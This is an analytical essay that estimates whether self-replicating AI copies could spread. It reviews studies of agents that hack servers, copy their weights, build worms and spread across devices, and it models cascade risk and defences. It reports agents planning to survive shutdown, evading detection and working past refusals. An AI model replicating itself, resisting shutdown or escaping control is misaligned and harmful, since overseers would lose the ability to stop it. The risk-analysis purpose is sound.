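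Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the copying step as a whole. The group, from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave its systems direct access to the target, so they didn't need to break in. One open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. Systems in the study also worked around missing software or hardware and planned how to survive a shutdown command. A good plan of that kind would lower μ, but we can't get a survival time for the formula from a plan made in a test.

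Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the break-in and the copying together. Each agent received one prompt and had to find the flaw in a web application, use it to take over the server, and leave a complete, working model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Took over the server | Copied the weights | Left a working model |
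|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months and is too large to be due to chance. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2–18% and 65–90%. OpenAI's models went from 0% (GPT-5) to 33% (GPT-5.4) in seven months. A small Qwen model (35 billion parameters) never succeeded, but its successor of the same size succeeded 13% of the time.

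But the oldest Claude model already took over the server every time, so the later ones improved only at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them, but the model it installed rarely responded. Opus 4.6 got nearly everything working. Most of these steps are ordinary system administration, which developers want their agents to be good at, so this part of q will probably keep rising even if nobody trains for replication. The results are much weaker evidence about the trend against well-defended servers.

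Counting refusals as failures lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 to 72% and for GPT-5.4 to 15%. The higher figures fit better when somebody launches copies on purpose, since that person can reword the request or remove an open model's safety training. Refusals might matter more for an agent that escapes without such help. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although success on its measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

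### Can the new system do it again?

A successor must be able to help start further copies. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new model answered queries, whether or not it could go on to make another copy. The commercial models couldn't copy themselves because their weights were on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, which succeeded on the same target only 19% of the time.

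So the 81% applies to a family's founder, not its descendants. If every copy tried five usable machines, a founder running on Opus 4.6 would start about four copies, but each descendant would start only 0.95 on average. The family would die out after an average of about 80 successors.

Later generations had lower success rates. When a Qwen3.5-122B system installed by an earlier agent attacked a second server, it succeeded 9% of the time, and the rate for a third server was 6%. Each generation faced a different flaw, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that copies get worse. In the second round, the agents took over the server in 94% of runs, but in nearly half of those runs they never started the helper agent that was supposed to copy the model, and many of the helpers they did start failed while moving the weights. The researchers' software started each new attack in these rounds.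 When the agent had to launch the next attack itself, 2 of 32 runs left a working model.

Air and colleagues also ran a chain without that help on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. One prompt started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine, and 2 hours and 41 minutes later there were three generations of successors. No human intervened, but the researchers had stored the address of the next target on each machine. The chain therefore shows that a 27-billion-parameter model can produce successors in the full sense, but not how many a copy would start if it had to find its own targets.

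In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and household devices, gave each machine a common weakness, and let a worm look for targets. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest line of descent in a run was typically about five generations, and the maximum across all runs was seven.

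About 88% of the machines the worm took over went on to run it. This was much higher than the Qwen models' rate in the Palisade tests, probably because most machines didn't need the weights. Only machines with a suitable graphics processor (GPU) ran the language model, and agents on the other machines sent their queries to those. These agents are still copies, since they can attack further machines, but several could fail together if the machine running their model went down.

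Dividing successors by copies is a poor way to calculate R, because in a closed network of n machines the result can never exceed (n − 1)/n, however good the worm is. Here it is 0.95. The number of generations is more informative. To produce about 20 successors in five generations, each copy that wasn't in the last generation would need to start about 1.5 others on average. The population doubled about every 1.6 days on average. Both numbers come from a network where every machine had a weakness and nobody removed any copies, so neither is a forecast for the internet. According to Gizmodo, the researchers expect such worms to become faster as devices and models improve.

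The Toronto study also gives a reason to distrust low scores from small models. Guan and colleagues argue that these models often reason well enough but lack technical details, so the study's software supplied those details as needed. The worm read published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training. Better supporting software could therefore raise q without a new model.

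### Eight simulated devices and one shared server

The October study by Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at much cheaper hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Macs and data-centre chips. The model already had access to the machine when the test started, so the test covers only one part of q.

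In a separate test, an agent started on one of eight emulated Android devices and tried to reach the others. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of 744 billion parameters, it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of itself. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices and ran on a separate server.

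That makes the test weaker evidence of reproduction than four successes in five trials would suggest. Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would have stopped the whole spread, and the study offers no evidence that the small models left behind could have kept spreading without it.

The result also differs from that of the Palisade tests, where a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded a third of the time. The Palisade agents had powerful GPU servers to work with, and a fresh helper agent took over the copying so that the first one didn't run out of working memory. A success rate depends on the combination of model, software and target, so it's risky to apply a rate from one setting to another.

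The success rate can also change from one generation to the next. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If nothing else changed, the same improvement would raise an R of 0.6 to 1.1, so a family of copies that looked certain to die out could cross the threshold of 1 without a new model.

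### Would a copy find enough machines?

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, but they didn't test this. The larger Qwen model needed two top-end GPUs and about 119 gigabytes of disk space. The researchers acknowledge that their targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw, no application firewall and no intrusion detection. Each also stored the server's login details where the agent could access them, which real web applications rarely do.

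La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes a similar admission from Anthropic. The emulated devices required no password, so the company treats its result as an upper bound on real-world success. Michael Bailey told Engadget that the exploit was trivial and that even misbehaving agents would struggle against well-secured devices.

Many devices are badly secured, though. Kimwolf, a botnet without AI, infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners can't patch many such devices and can only throw them away. These boxes are cheap, which makes them easy to take over but also poor hosts. Anthropic needed 15 of them to run one 26-billion-parameter model.

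If a copy needs 15 boxes, taking over one box adds only a fifteenth of a copy, which changes κ. A cascade of 1,000 copies running at once would need 15,000 boxes. A botnet of Kimwolf's size could hold about 133,000 copies, but Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that the whole botnet would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre GPUs.

Bailey expects a real AI botnet to put only a small coordination tool on most devices, with instructions coming from elsewhere. This would make it much easier for the botnet to spread, but the tools wouldn't be copies of the AI. Under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule, a controller with two million such devices could count as a single copy with an R of zero.

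A capable model does fit on GPU servers, but there are far fewer of them, and their owners have more reason to guard them. Models that fit on ordinary gaming computers would fall between these two cases. Air and colleagues say their two smaller successful models are already small enough for the best consumer GPUs, but they tested those models on data-centre hardware.

### How long would a copy last?

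Sceptics expect somebody to notice a copy quickly. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate itself at present.

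Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move large models around all the time. Their agents also transferred the weights in several ways, and some downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the first machine. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time for a company to detect a break-in was ten days, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant.

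Taken literally, these figures give a very high R. A copy that lasts ten days and makes one attempt an hour makes 240 attempts. With a 6% success rate and a usable target every time, it would start about 14 successors. If only one attempt in 20 found a usable target, R would be 0.7. But the ten-day figure comes from break-ins before any AI copy existed, and an unknown model running a company's GPUs at full load might be much easier to spot. The sceptics are probably right about offices where such traffic is rare, but their objection is weaker for companies that rent out GPUs, where it is normal. Researchers could measure how long staff take to notice a harmless imitation of a copy, but none of these experiments included defenders. Guan and colleagues also deliberately didn't make their worm hide, so their results don't show how long a copy could go unnoticed.

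On cheap devices, each attempt would take much longer. The 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4 26B, produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second across the 15 boxes. Anthropic estimates that, at that speed, setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' combined work, even at the fastest rate. Because the agents would share that work, they could go from one device to two million in 21 doublings. At 28 hours per doubling, this would take less than a month if every attempt succeeded and no copy was lost.

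Losses are therefore the important question, and there is at least one comparison for these devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers weren't notified. If the risk of removal is constant, infections lasted about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification.

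| Time per attempt | Successors needed per attempt for R = 1, no notification | Successors needed per attempt for R = 1, with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 150 hours | 0.60 | 1.13 |

If each attempt takes 28 hours, a model that can do the job at all seems able to reach the threshold. At 150 hours with quarantine, a copy that adds one successor per success would die out even if it never failed. A model spread over 15 boxes would be even more fragile, because each box holds a different part of it. If each box lasted 10.4 days on average and they failed independently, the first would fail after about 17 hours. The copy would need to keep spare boxes or find replacements quickly.

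These numbers depend on AI copies lasting about as long as Mirai infections did. Owners could notice the copies sooner because of their heavy traffic and constant computing, but a copy that adapted to attempts to remove it could last longer.

### The forecast for small models

Anthropic expects capable models to run on cheap hardware soon. Zhou and Freeman write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability.

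Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget he would have forecast summer 2027, though he thinks Anthropic may know more than he does. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, who found the research unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. No later check of the forecast was publicly known as of late November 2026.

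A general index is a rough guide to this ability. In the Palisade tests, success rose from 16% to 81% between two Claude models released three months apart, so small models could reach the threshold suddenly, and earlier or later than a smooth trend implies. A small model that reached GLM-5.2's level could complete only the same simplified sequence, and it would still face the same slow TV boxes and the same chance of owners unplugging them.

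### What range of R do the results support?

The measured success rates don't support any useful range for R outside a laboratory. R can be above one when weak targets are plentiful and there are no defenders, as the Toronto worm's growth suggests. But the same success rates fit an R close to zero if targets are realistically scarce or shutdown is quick. It helps to split q into the chance of finding a usable machine and the chance of succeeding there, because the experiments measured only the chance of succeeding.

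| Part of the formula | Best available evidence | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a usable machine | None for the open internet | How often a copy's search would lead to one |
| Success on a usable machine | 0% to 81% on prepared servers | Success against defended machines |
| Copies added per success (κ) | One in the Palisade tests, by design | The average when a copy can choose its targets |
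| Share of copies lost per attempt (μ) | Detection times for human intruders, and Mirai's removal rates | How long any AI copy survives when people try to remove it |

Expert opinion doesn't fill these gaps. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of specialists. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the capability became widely available. The estimate concerns damage, which a worm could cause without carrying a language model, and GovAI stresses its uncertainty. Crawley and Tanaka likewise don't claim to know whether today's agents are near the threshold.

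For cheap household devices, R was probably far below one in October 2026, because the only model that could finish the sequence was too large to fit on them. It is unclear whether R was above one for GPU servers. If Qwen3.6-27B kept its 33% success rate outside of tests, a copy would need to try just over three usable servers in its lifetime to bring R above one.

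## What happens when introductions are not independent?

The formula for the chance of at least one large cascade, 1 − (1 − p)^N, assumes that introductions are independent. Nobody knows whether R is above one for AI copies on GPU servers, but the answer is probably much the same for all of them. If a thousand introductions would either all cause a large cascade or all fail to, the formula can greatly overstate the risk, but it can understate the risk just as badly if some introductions make others more likely to cause one.

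### One unknown or a thousand

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that R is 1.1 and a 99% chance that no cascade is possible. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, a cluster with R = 1.1 has a 17.6% chance of never dying out. If the 1% chance applies separately to each of 1,000 introductions, each has a 0.176% chance of starting a cluster that never dies out, and the chance that at least one does is about 83%. If R is instead the same for all 1,000, that chance is at most 1%, because there is a 99% chance that none of them can start a cascade.

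An average of 1.76 clusters take off whether their chances are separate or shared. With separate chances, the number would usually be between zero and four. With a shared chance, it would be zero 99% of the time and about 176 the other 1%.

Shared uncertainty about p always makes a cascade less likely than it would be if p were known to equal its average. As p rises, the chance of no cascade, (1 − p)^N, falls steeply and then flattens out, so its average over several possible values of p is higher than its value at the average p.

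Reality probably lies somewhere between one shared chance and a thousand separate ones. Suppose the 1,000 introductions involve several models, and each model separately has a 1% chance of an R of 1.1:

| Number of models | Introductions per model | Chance that at least one cluster takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 83% |

If every introduction uses the same model, the first 12 bring the risk to 0.9%, and the other 988 add almost nothing. A run of failures is also much more reassuring than it would be if the introductions were independent. If the first 12 all died out, the chance that R is 1.1 would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. That lower estimate would hold only while the model, its targets and the defences stayed the same.

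The ceiling is low only because of the invented 1% figure. If there were a 30% chance that R is 1.1, a dozen introductions would bring the risk to 27%. When introductions share the same R, the risk depends less on their number and more on our uncertainty about R.

### Four companies, one fault

In the summer of 2026, incidents at several AI companies turned out to have the same cause. Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, had accidentally given models internet access. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the issue also affected OpenAI and Google. Irregular told the companies about the issue in late July,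 but they disclosed it separately.

Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests. OpenAI's Hugging Face attack seems to have had a different cause. Pardesi and Dey describe an OpenAI agent that got online through a previously unknown vulnerability.

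None of these incidents was clearly an introduction. If the incidents with the shared cause had been introductions, they would count as one event for estimating λ, as would the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. More affected clients would raise the number of incidents, but those incidents would still have the same cause.

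Copies that run on the same model share its abilities and weaknesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a distinction from investing to such shared weaknesses. When each agent runs its own model, a fault stays local and such faults average out across a large fleet, but a fault in a model that all the agents share reaches every agent at once, and adding more agents doesn't average it out.

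Introductions of models from different developers may be less independent than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At that level, averaging the three forecasts reduces the error only about as much as averaging 1.2 forecasts with unrelated errors would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or an architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Forecasting and answering test questions are very different from replicating, so this is weak evidence that copies would fail at the same steps. If they do, introductions may become less independent as models improve.

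Many models can also share vulnerabilities and defences. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, lists several ways losses can occur together, including a flaw at one of the three providers that hold about 80% of the market, a jailbreak that works on every model, and a hole in a protocol that nearly all agents use. Even without a flaw, a new release can change the risk for everyone by suddenly enabling agents to do more, as Anthropic's Mythos did.

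### Defenders learn, and so do attackers

A shared cause helps defenders in one way, because a single repair can protect against many introductions. Irregular says it has no open issues left, so that fault has presumably stopped causing incidents.

This kind of learning helps more the earlier it happens. With 1,000 introductions at R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the chance of at least one 1,000-copy cascade is 79%. About 16 clusters are expected to reach 100 copies and 1.55 to reach 1,000, so a cluster that has reached 100 has about a 10% chance of reaching 1,000. Suppose clusters come one after another and defenders notice the first one to reach 100 copies. They are too late to stop it, but they fix the weakness it used, which rules out any later large cascade. The risk then falls from 79% to about 10%. If defenders notice only when a cluster reaches 1,000 copies, the risk of a first large cascade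 is still 79%, and they can prevent only later ones.

Early clusters can also use up targets. In the earlier example of a flaw in only 5,000 reachable machines, suppose each copy permanently removes one machine as a target because the owner later cleans and patches it. A year's 1,000 introductions at an initial R of 0.9 would then produce about 2,800 copies instead of 10,000, and R would fall to about 0.4 by the end of the year. A steady supply of new vulnerable devices would weaken this effect.

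But people who launch copies can read the same incident reports as defenders, and copies can pass on what they learn, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Defences can also select for copies that resist them. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections. Suppose a patch cuts R from 0.9 to 0.45 for 99% of the copies running, while the other 1% use a different method and keep an R of 0.9. Both groups shrink, but after seven generations the resistant copies outnumber the rest. The average R climbs back towards 0.9 although no copy has changed. If the resistant copies had an R of 1.1 instead, the population would fall after the patch and then grow again.

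How long attackers keep an advantage also matters. In one of Cadotte's examples, a population starts at one unit, and each generation has a 50% chance of being favourable to reproduction. The population reaches three units within two generations only if both are favourable. The chance of this is 50% if conditions never change and zero if they alternate. It would be 25% if each generation's conditions were independent. For AI copies, a favourable period could be the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its repair, so a patch that arrives within one generation could prevent growth that a slower one would allow.

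The formula that assumes independence probably overestimates the risk of a large cascade if defenders learn from small clusters, and underestimates it if each failure makes the next attempt better. Nobody can yet measure whether defenders or attackers learn faster, because there are no publicly known clusters of AI copies.

### When copies work together

In Crawley and Tanaka's main model, agents make one joint attempt at a time to add more agents. A population of N agents succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κN agents on average. It loses μN agents over the same interval, so

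R = κp(N)/μ

This is the same formula as for agents that work alone, except that the chance of success, and therefore R, depends on the size of the population.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the number of paths, so searching deeper quickly becomes expensive. They assume that each extra level solves the same share of the cases that have failed so far, and that twice as many agents can do twice as much useful searching. Under these assumptions, the chance of failure falls by the same proportion each time the population doubles:

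1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β, the *collaboration gain*, sets how much extra agents help.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that 10% of joint attempts succeed. The population needs a success rate of 20% to sustain itself. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so going from 90% failure to 80% takes nearly five doublings:

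critical size = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

| Agents working together | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 64 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 256 | 18% | 0.92 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

The population shrinks on average below the critical size and grows above it, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

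The exact critical size means little because small changes in the inputs change it a lot. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, those two values give critical sizes of about 1,800 and 90. With the example's original β of 0.035, raising losses by a quarter would increase the critical size from 463 to about 2,900.

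### What the critical size depends on

The most important assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. With κ at 0.1, a success adds an average of 1.6 agents to a population of 16 and 46 to a population of 463. This makes sense if one discovery, such as a flaw in a widely used cloud service, lets every agent set up others at the same time, but not if a success only opens up one server. In that case, a population of 463 would succeed twice as often as one of 16 but gain no more each time, while losing about 29 times as many agents, so it would shrink much faster.

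The result also depends on a constant loss rate. In the example, the success rate doubles as the population grows from 16 agents to 463. If the larger population attracted enough attention to double the share of agents lost as well, R would still be 0.5. Crawley and Tanaka's main model also assumes that targets don't become scarcer.

The paper does test the assumption that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. If some effort is wasted, so that useful work grows only as N^0.72, the critical size rises to about 1,714 agents. If useful work levels off because communication is a bottleneck, the critical size is about 550 with the paper's chosen settings. If agents interfere with one another, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. In this last version, reducing β from 0.035 to 0.033 would prevent growth at any size.

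There is reasonable evidence that more agents help with some tasks, but the evidence that they help with replication is indirect. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment with up to 1,024 agents on software tasks, in which the success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of agents. They also cite research in which coordination overhead limited or cancelled the benefit. OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for teams of up to 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

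### Two kinds of copy that need each other

Cadotte describes a simpler kind of cooperation, between two lineages with different strengths. One might supply stolen credentials, for instance, while the other supplies computing power. Let U₁ and U₂ be the sizes of the two lineages, in arbitrary units. From one generation to the next, the first lineage is multiplied by

0.75 + 0.75 × U₂/(1 + U₂)

and the second by the same expression with U₁ in place of U₂. Without its partner, each lineage shrinks by a quarter per generation. It grows only while its partner's size is above 0.5.

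If both introductions start at size 1, their combined size grows from 2 to about 4.5 after five generations, 19 after ten and 128 after fifteen. Either one alone would have shrunk to 0.013 after fifteen generations. If both start at 0.25 or less, both die out.

The outcome depends on the balance between the two lineages as well as their total. Starting them at 2 and 0.1 gives a slightly larger total than starting them at 1 and 1, but the large lineage shrinks too quickly to keep supporting the small one. The small lineage grows at first, but both are declining by the thirteenth generation.

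A laboratory that tested each lineage separately would find an R of 0.75 and expect four copies per introduction. That estimate would be correct until enough copies of both lineages were running at the same time. Cadotte chose the numbers to show that the estimate can fail in this way, and his equations don't limit growth. Nobody has fitted either his model or Crawley and Tanaka's to data from real replication.

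### All at once or a few at a time

If copies don't affect one another, the timing of introductions doesn't change the chance that one of them starts a large cascade. If a population must reach a critical size to keep growing, timing can decide whether a large cascade happens. It also makes more sense to count cooperating copies as one population, even if they descend from different introductions.

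Suppose the copies in Crawley and Tanaka's example make ten joint attempts a day. Each success adds one copy for every ten running, and 2% of copies disappear during each attempt. If 1,000 introductions arrive evenly over a year, the population settles at about 37 copies, with an R of about 0.63. If all 1,000 arrive on the same day and work together, they start above the critical size of 463. The population grows by about 2% a day at first and doubles in a little over three weeks.

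A steady stream of introductions can also cross the threshold if it is fast enough. In this example, the population levels off only if fewer than about 1,800 introductions arrive per year. At 2,000 a year, it would pass the critical size after about eleven months and keep growing even if the introductions then stopped. Under the simple formula λ/(1 − R), doubling introductions from 1,000 to 2,000 a year would only double the number of copies.

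These figures assume that the population follows its average, which is less likely when growth depends on a few big successes. Suppose the copies together made only one attempt a day, a success doubled the population before losses, and 20% of copies disappeared each day. The average growth would be the same, but most populations that started with 1,000 copies would shrink while a few became very large. A typical population would grow only if it started with at least about 7,800 copies.

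Biologists have studied the same question for invasive species. *Decomposing propagule pressure* (Wittmann, Metzler and colleagues, 2014) compared few large introductions with many small ones, keeping the average number of arrivals the same. Large introductions led to faster invasions when the population tended to shrink at every size or had to get past a difficult stage before it could grow. Frequent small introductions were faster when the population tended to grow from the start. In her thesis, Wittmann compares this to sport, where a weak team has a better chance in a short knockout tournament than in a long league because it needs luck, which evens out over many games.

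In *Parsing propagule pressure*, Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018) gave 842 populations of flour beetles 20 beetles each, in favorable conditions where they expected numbers to rise by about 20% per generation. Some populations received all 20 at once, while others received them over several generations. By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations that received four beetles in each of five generations were still alive, compared with about 80% of those that received all 20 at the start. Later arrivals had restarted many populations that had died out. But the populations with staggered arrivals had also had less time to die out since their last beetles arrived. Three generations after each group's last arrivals, survival in the two groups did not clearly differ.

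Data from real invasions are harder to interpret. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* combined studies of many plants and animals and found that success depended most on the number of founders when that number was between 10 and 100. A critical population size could produce this pattern, but so could chance. If R is 1.1 and individuals don't affect one another, the chance that a population survives rises from 18% with one founder to 86% with ten and practically 100% with a hundred. To detect cooperation between AI copies, researchers would have to measure whether R rises with the number of copies.

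Arriving together also has a disadvantage for the copies, because they all face the same defences. Wittmann and colleagues note that in earlier models, introductions spread out in time and space do better when conditions vary, since some will probably arrive in a good period. A thousand copies released on one day might all fail because companies had just patched the flaw they relied on, while a thousand spread over a year would probably include some that arrived before a patch. A steady stream is therefore more dangerous than simultaneous release if each copy mainly needs good timing, but less dangerous if copies need one another's help.

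## Is it better to cut introductions or to cut reproduction per copy?

Either halving introductions or lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected number of copies, but the two can have very different effects on the chance of a large cascade. As Cadotte points out, what to limit depends on the objective, which could be the total number of copies over all time, the peak number running or the chance of crossing some threshold. If the aim were that no copy should ever run, only introductions would matter. For most other aims, the better choice depends on R, and often on the dispersion k as well.

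### Fewer copies in total

The expected total is λ/(1 − R), so 1% fewer introductions means 1% fewer copies. A 1% cut in R can reduce the total by much more because it also reduces how much each successor reproduces.

Take 1,000 introductions at R = 0.9, which lead to 10,000 copies on average. Preventing 1% of the introductions, or ten, prevents 100 copies on average. Lowering R by 1% has the same effect as stopping 100 copies, 1% of the total, from starting any successors. Each would have had R/(1 − R) = 9 descendants on average, so this prevents about 900 copies. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) derives the same expression, R/(1 − R), for the infections averted when one infected person isolates before infecting anybody. This expression depends only on the average R, however uneven transmission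 is.

A small percentage cut in R therefore prevents R/(1 − R) times as many copies as the same percentage cut in λ. This ratio is 99 at R = 0.99, 9 at 0.9, 4 at 0.8 and 1 at 0.5. When R is below 0.5, cutting introductions prevents more copies.

The ratio is exact only for very small cuts. A 1% cut in R prevents about 830 copies, because some of the copies it stops would have descended from others that it also stops. The advantage of cutting R shrinks further for bigger cuts. Halving R from 0.9 to 0.45 leaves about 1,800 copies, while halving introductions leaves 5,000. Cutting either one by 89% leaves about 1,100 copies. Beyond that, cutting introductions does better, since the 1,000 introduced copies would still run even at R = 0.

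Stopping a copy late helps less. If the copy has already started a third of its successors, stopping it prevents an average of six further copies instead of nine.

For cheap household devices, where R was probably far below one in October 2026, these ratios favour cutting introductions. On GPU servers the better choice is unclear, because R might be close to zero or above one. Not knowing R is another reason to cut introductions, since halving them halves the expected total at any R below one. The benefit of lowering R depends on its starting value: taking 0.1 off R halves the total if R was 0.9, but reduces it by only 17% if R was 0.5.

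A growing source also makes introductions more important. In the earlier example, where the fleet of authorised agents grows by 10% per generation, the ratio at R = 0.9 is 4.5 instead of nine. Lowering R to 0.8 would eventually reduce the number of copies by a third, and halving the share of agents that leak copies would reduce it by half, though the number would keep growing in either case.

### The chance of one large cascade

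Whether we cut introductions or reproduction per copy matters much more for a cascade of 1,000 copies. We calculated the figures below from the Borel and negative binomial formulas for cluster sizes, using invented inputs rather than data from a study.

| Outcome of 1,000 introductions at R = 0.9 | No change | Introductions halved | R lowered to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total of copies | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
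| Expected clusters of 100 or more, Poisson successors | 17 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Expected clusters of 100 or more, k = 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Chance of at least one cluster of 1,000 or more, Poisson successors | 1% | 0.5% | about 1 in 17 billion |
| Chance of at least one cluster of 1,000 or more, k = 0.1 | 79% | 54% | 9% |

If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, lowering R to 0.8 makes a 1,000-copy cascade about 170 million times less likely, while halving introductions only halves the chance. If the number of successors varies greatly between copies, lowering R is still clearly better against a 1,000-copy cascade, but by a much smaller margin. In that case, the two measures work about equally well against clusters of 100 copies.

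The difference comes from how a cluster reaches 1,000 copies. With Poisson successors, hundreds of copies must together produce slightly more successors than average, and lowering the average makes this much less likely. The size beyond which clusters become very rare falls from 187 copies at R = 0.9 to 43 at R = 0.8, so a cluster of 1,000 is five times that size at R = 0.9 and 23 times at R = 0.8.

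With k = 0.1, a few prolific copies can account for most of the spread. If a measure reduces every copy's spread by the same 11%, a copy that would have started 40 successors still starts about 36. The size beyond which clusters become very rare falls from about 1,900 copies to about 420, and a cluster of 1,000 copies is only 2.4 times the lower figure.

Even so, the chance of a large cascade is more sensitive to R than to the number of introductions. With k = 0.1, lowering R from 0.9 to 0.87 reduces that chance as much as halving introductions does. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, lowering R to 0.895 is enough. Reducing the chance from 79% to 9% through introductions alone would mean cutting them from 1,000 to about 63.

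A k of 0.1 is a guess for AI copies, but not an extreme one. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k for COVID-19 at about 0.1, suggesting that around 10% of infected people caused 80% of further infections. Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023) give a range of 0.1 to 0.2 in *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*.

### Stopping the most productive copies

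If a few copies start most of the successors, defenders could concentrate on those copies, for example by preventing any copy from starting more than 12 successors. At R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, only 1.5% of copies would otherwise exceed this limit, but enforcing it lowers R to 0.79. The chance that 1,000 introductions produce a 1,000-copy cascade then falls from 79% to about 1.6%. If defenders instead lowered R to 0.79 by reducing every copy's spread equally, the chance would be about 6.5%.

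The cap works better because it prevents the large bursts of copying that bring a cluster to 1,000 copies. Defenders also don't need to know in advance which copies will be prolific, though they would have to notice a prolific copy before it produces its thirteenth successor.

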